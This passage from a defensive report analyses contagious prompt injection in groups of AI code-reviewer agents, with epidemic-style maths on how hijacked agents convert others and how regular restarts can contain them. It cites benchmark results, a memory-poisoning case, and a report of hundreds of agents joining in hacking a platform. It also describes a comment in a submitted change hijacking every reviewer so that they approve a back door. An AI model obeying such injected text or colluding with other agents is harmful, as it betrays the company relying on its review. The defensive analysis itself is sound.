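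Suppose there are 100 reviewers, so f can be at most 33, and one of them starts out malicious. In each round, every malicious reviewer converts one honest colleague, so the number of malicious reviewers doubles. It reaches 32 after five rounds and 64 after six, which exceeds the limit. A group of 1,000 reviewers, with f = 333, would exceed its limit only three rounds later, so a larger group is a poor defence against this kind of growth.

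Real groups of agents differ widely in how easily an attack spreads. An and colleagues tested a contagious prompt, designed to waste the agents' computing resources, on groups with various roles and connections. Among groups with the same connections, the attack worked almost every time for some sets of roles but hardly ever for others. A company therefore can't judge the risk from a diagram of which agents talk to which.

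An and colleagues' full benchmark contains 28 attacks and 1,356 test cases, run on six well-known multi-agent systems. Defences developed in simplified settings often failed in these systems, and some made the attacks more effective. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a small Qwen model, all far behind the best models of late 2026, so the success rates may not apply to newer agents.

A majority of agents can join an attack in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unsanctioned message board took part in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

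The safer design described earlier, in which a program exchanges and counts the verdicts, also stops this kind of spread, because a one-word verdict is too short to contain an instruction. If the company lets reviewers discuss a change, it has to plan for the possibility that more of them will become malicious during the discussion.

### Restarting instances regularly

A company can also try to return instances to an honest state faster than an attacker takes them over. The mobile adversary model discussed earlier describes this situation.

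Restarting works very well when attacks are independent and slow. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking each of ten reviewers on any given day. Without restarts, each reviewer has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of being malicious after 30 days, and the chance of having more than three malicious reviewers is about 25%. If the company restarts all the reviewers every day and each restart fully cleans them, the chance of having more than three malicious reviewers on at least one of the 30 days is about 0.006%.

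When malicious reviewers convert others, restarts have to keep pace with the conversion. Let x be the malicious fraction of a large group. Suppose a malicious reviewer would convert β colleagues per hour if all the others were honest, and each reviewer restarts μ times per hour on average, at random times. A standard model of epidemics gives

rate of change of x = βx(1 − x) − μx.

The first term shrinks as fewer honest reviewers remain to convert. If μ is at least β, the attack dies out. Otherwise, x settles at 1 − μ/β. For example, if β = 3, restarting each reviewer every 30 minutes on average leaves a third of the group malicious, which is too many for the classical bound. Restarting each one at least every 20 minutes on average makes the attack die out. In a group of ten, the number of malicious reviewers could rise above f by chance even when the average looks safe, so the company would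 need a margin.

Frequent restarts interrupt long reviews, which may be a serious problem if reading a change takes an hour. The company also has to choose between restarting all the reviewers together and restarting them in turn. Restarting them in turn keeps the group working, but malicious reviewers that are still running can convert the restarted ones again as soon as they return. Restarting them all together avoids this but stops all reviews for a time.

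Neither schedule helps if the cause survives the restart. Chu describes how a document found in a routine web search can alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. To clean such an agent, the company would have to restore its memory from a copy made before the attack, but the company may not know when the attack began.

Restarts also come too late for an attack that reaches every instance at once. If a comment in a submitted change hijacks all ten reviewers as they read it, they can approve the change within minutes. Daily restarts would limit how long the reviewers stayed malicious, but the back door would already be on the company's servers.
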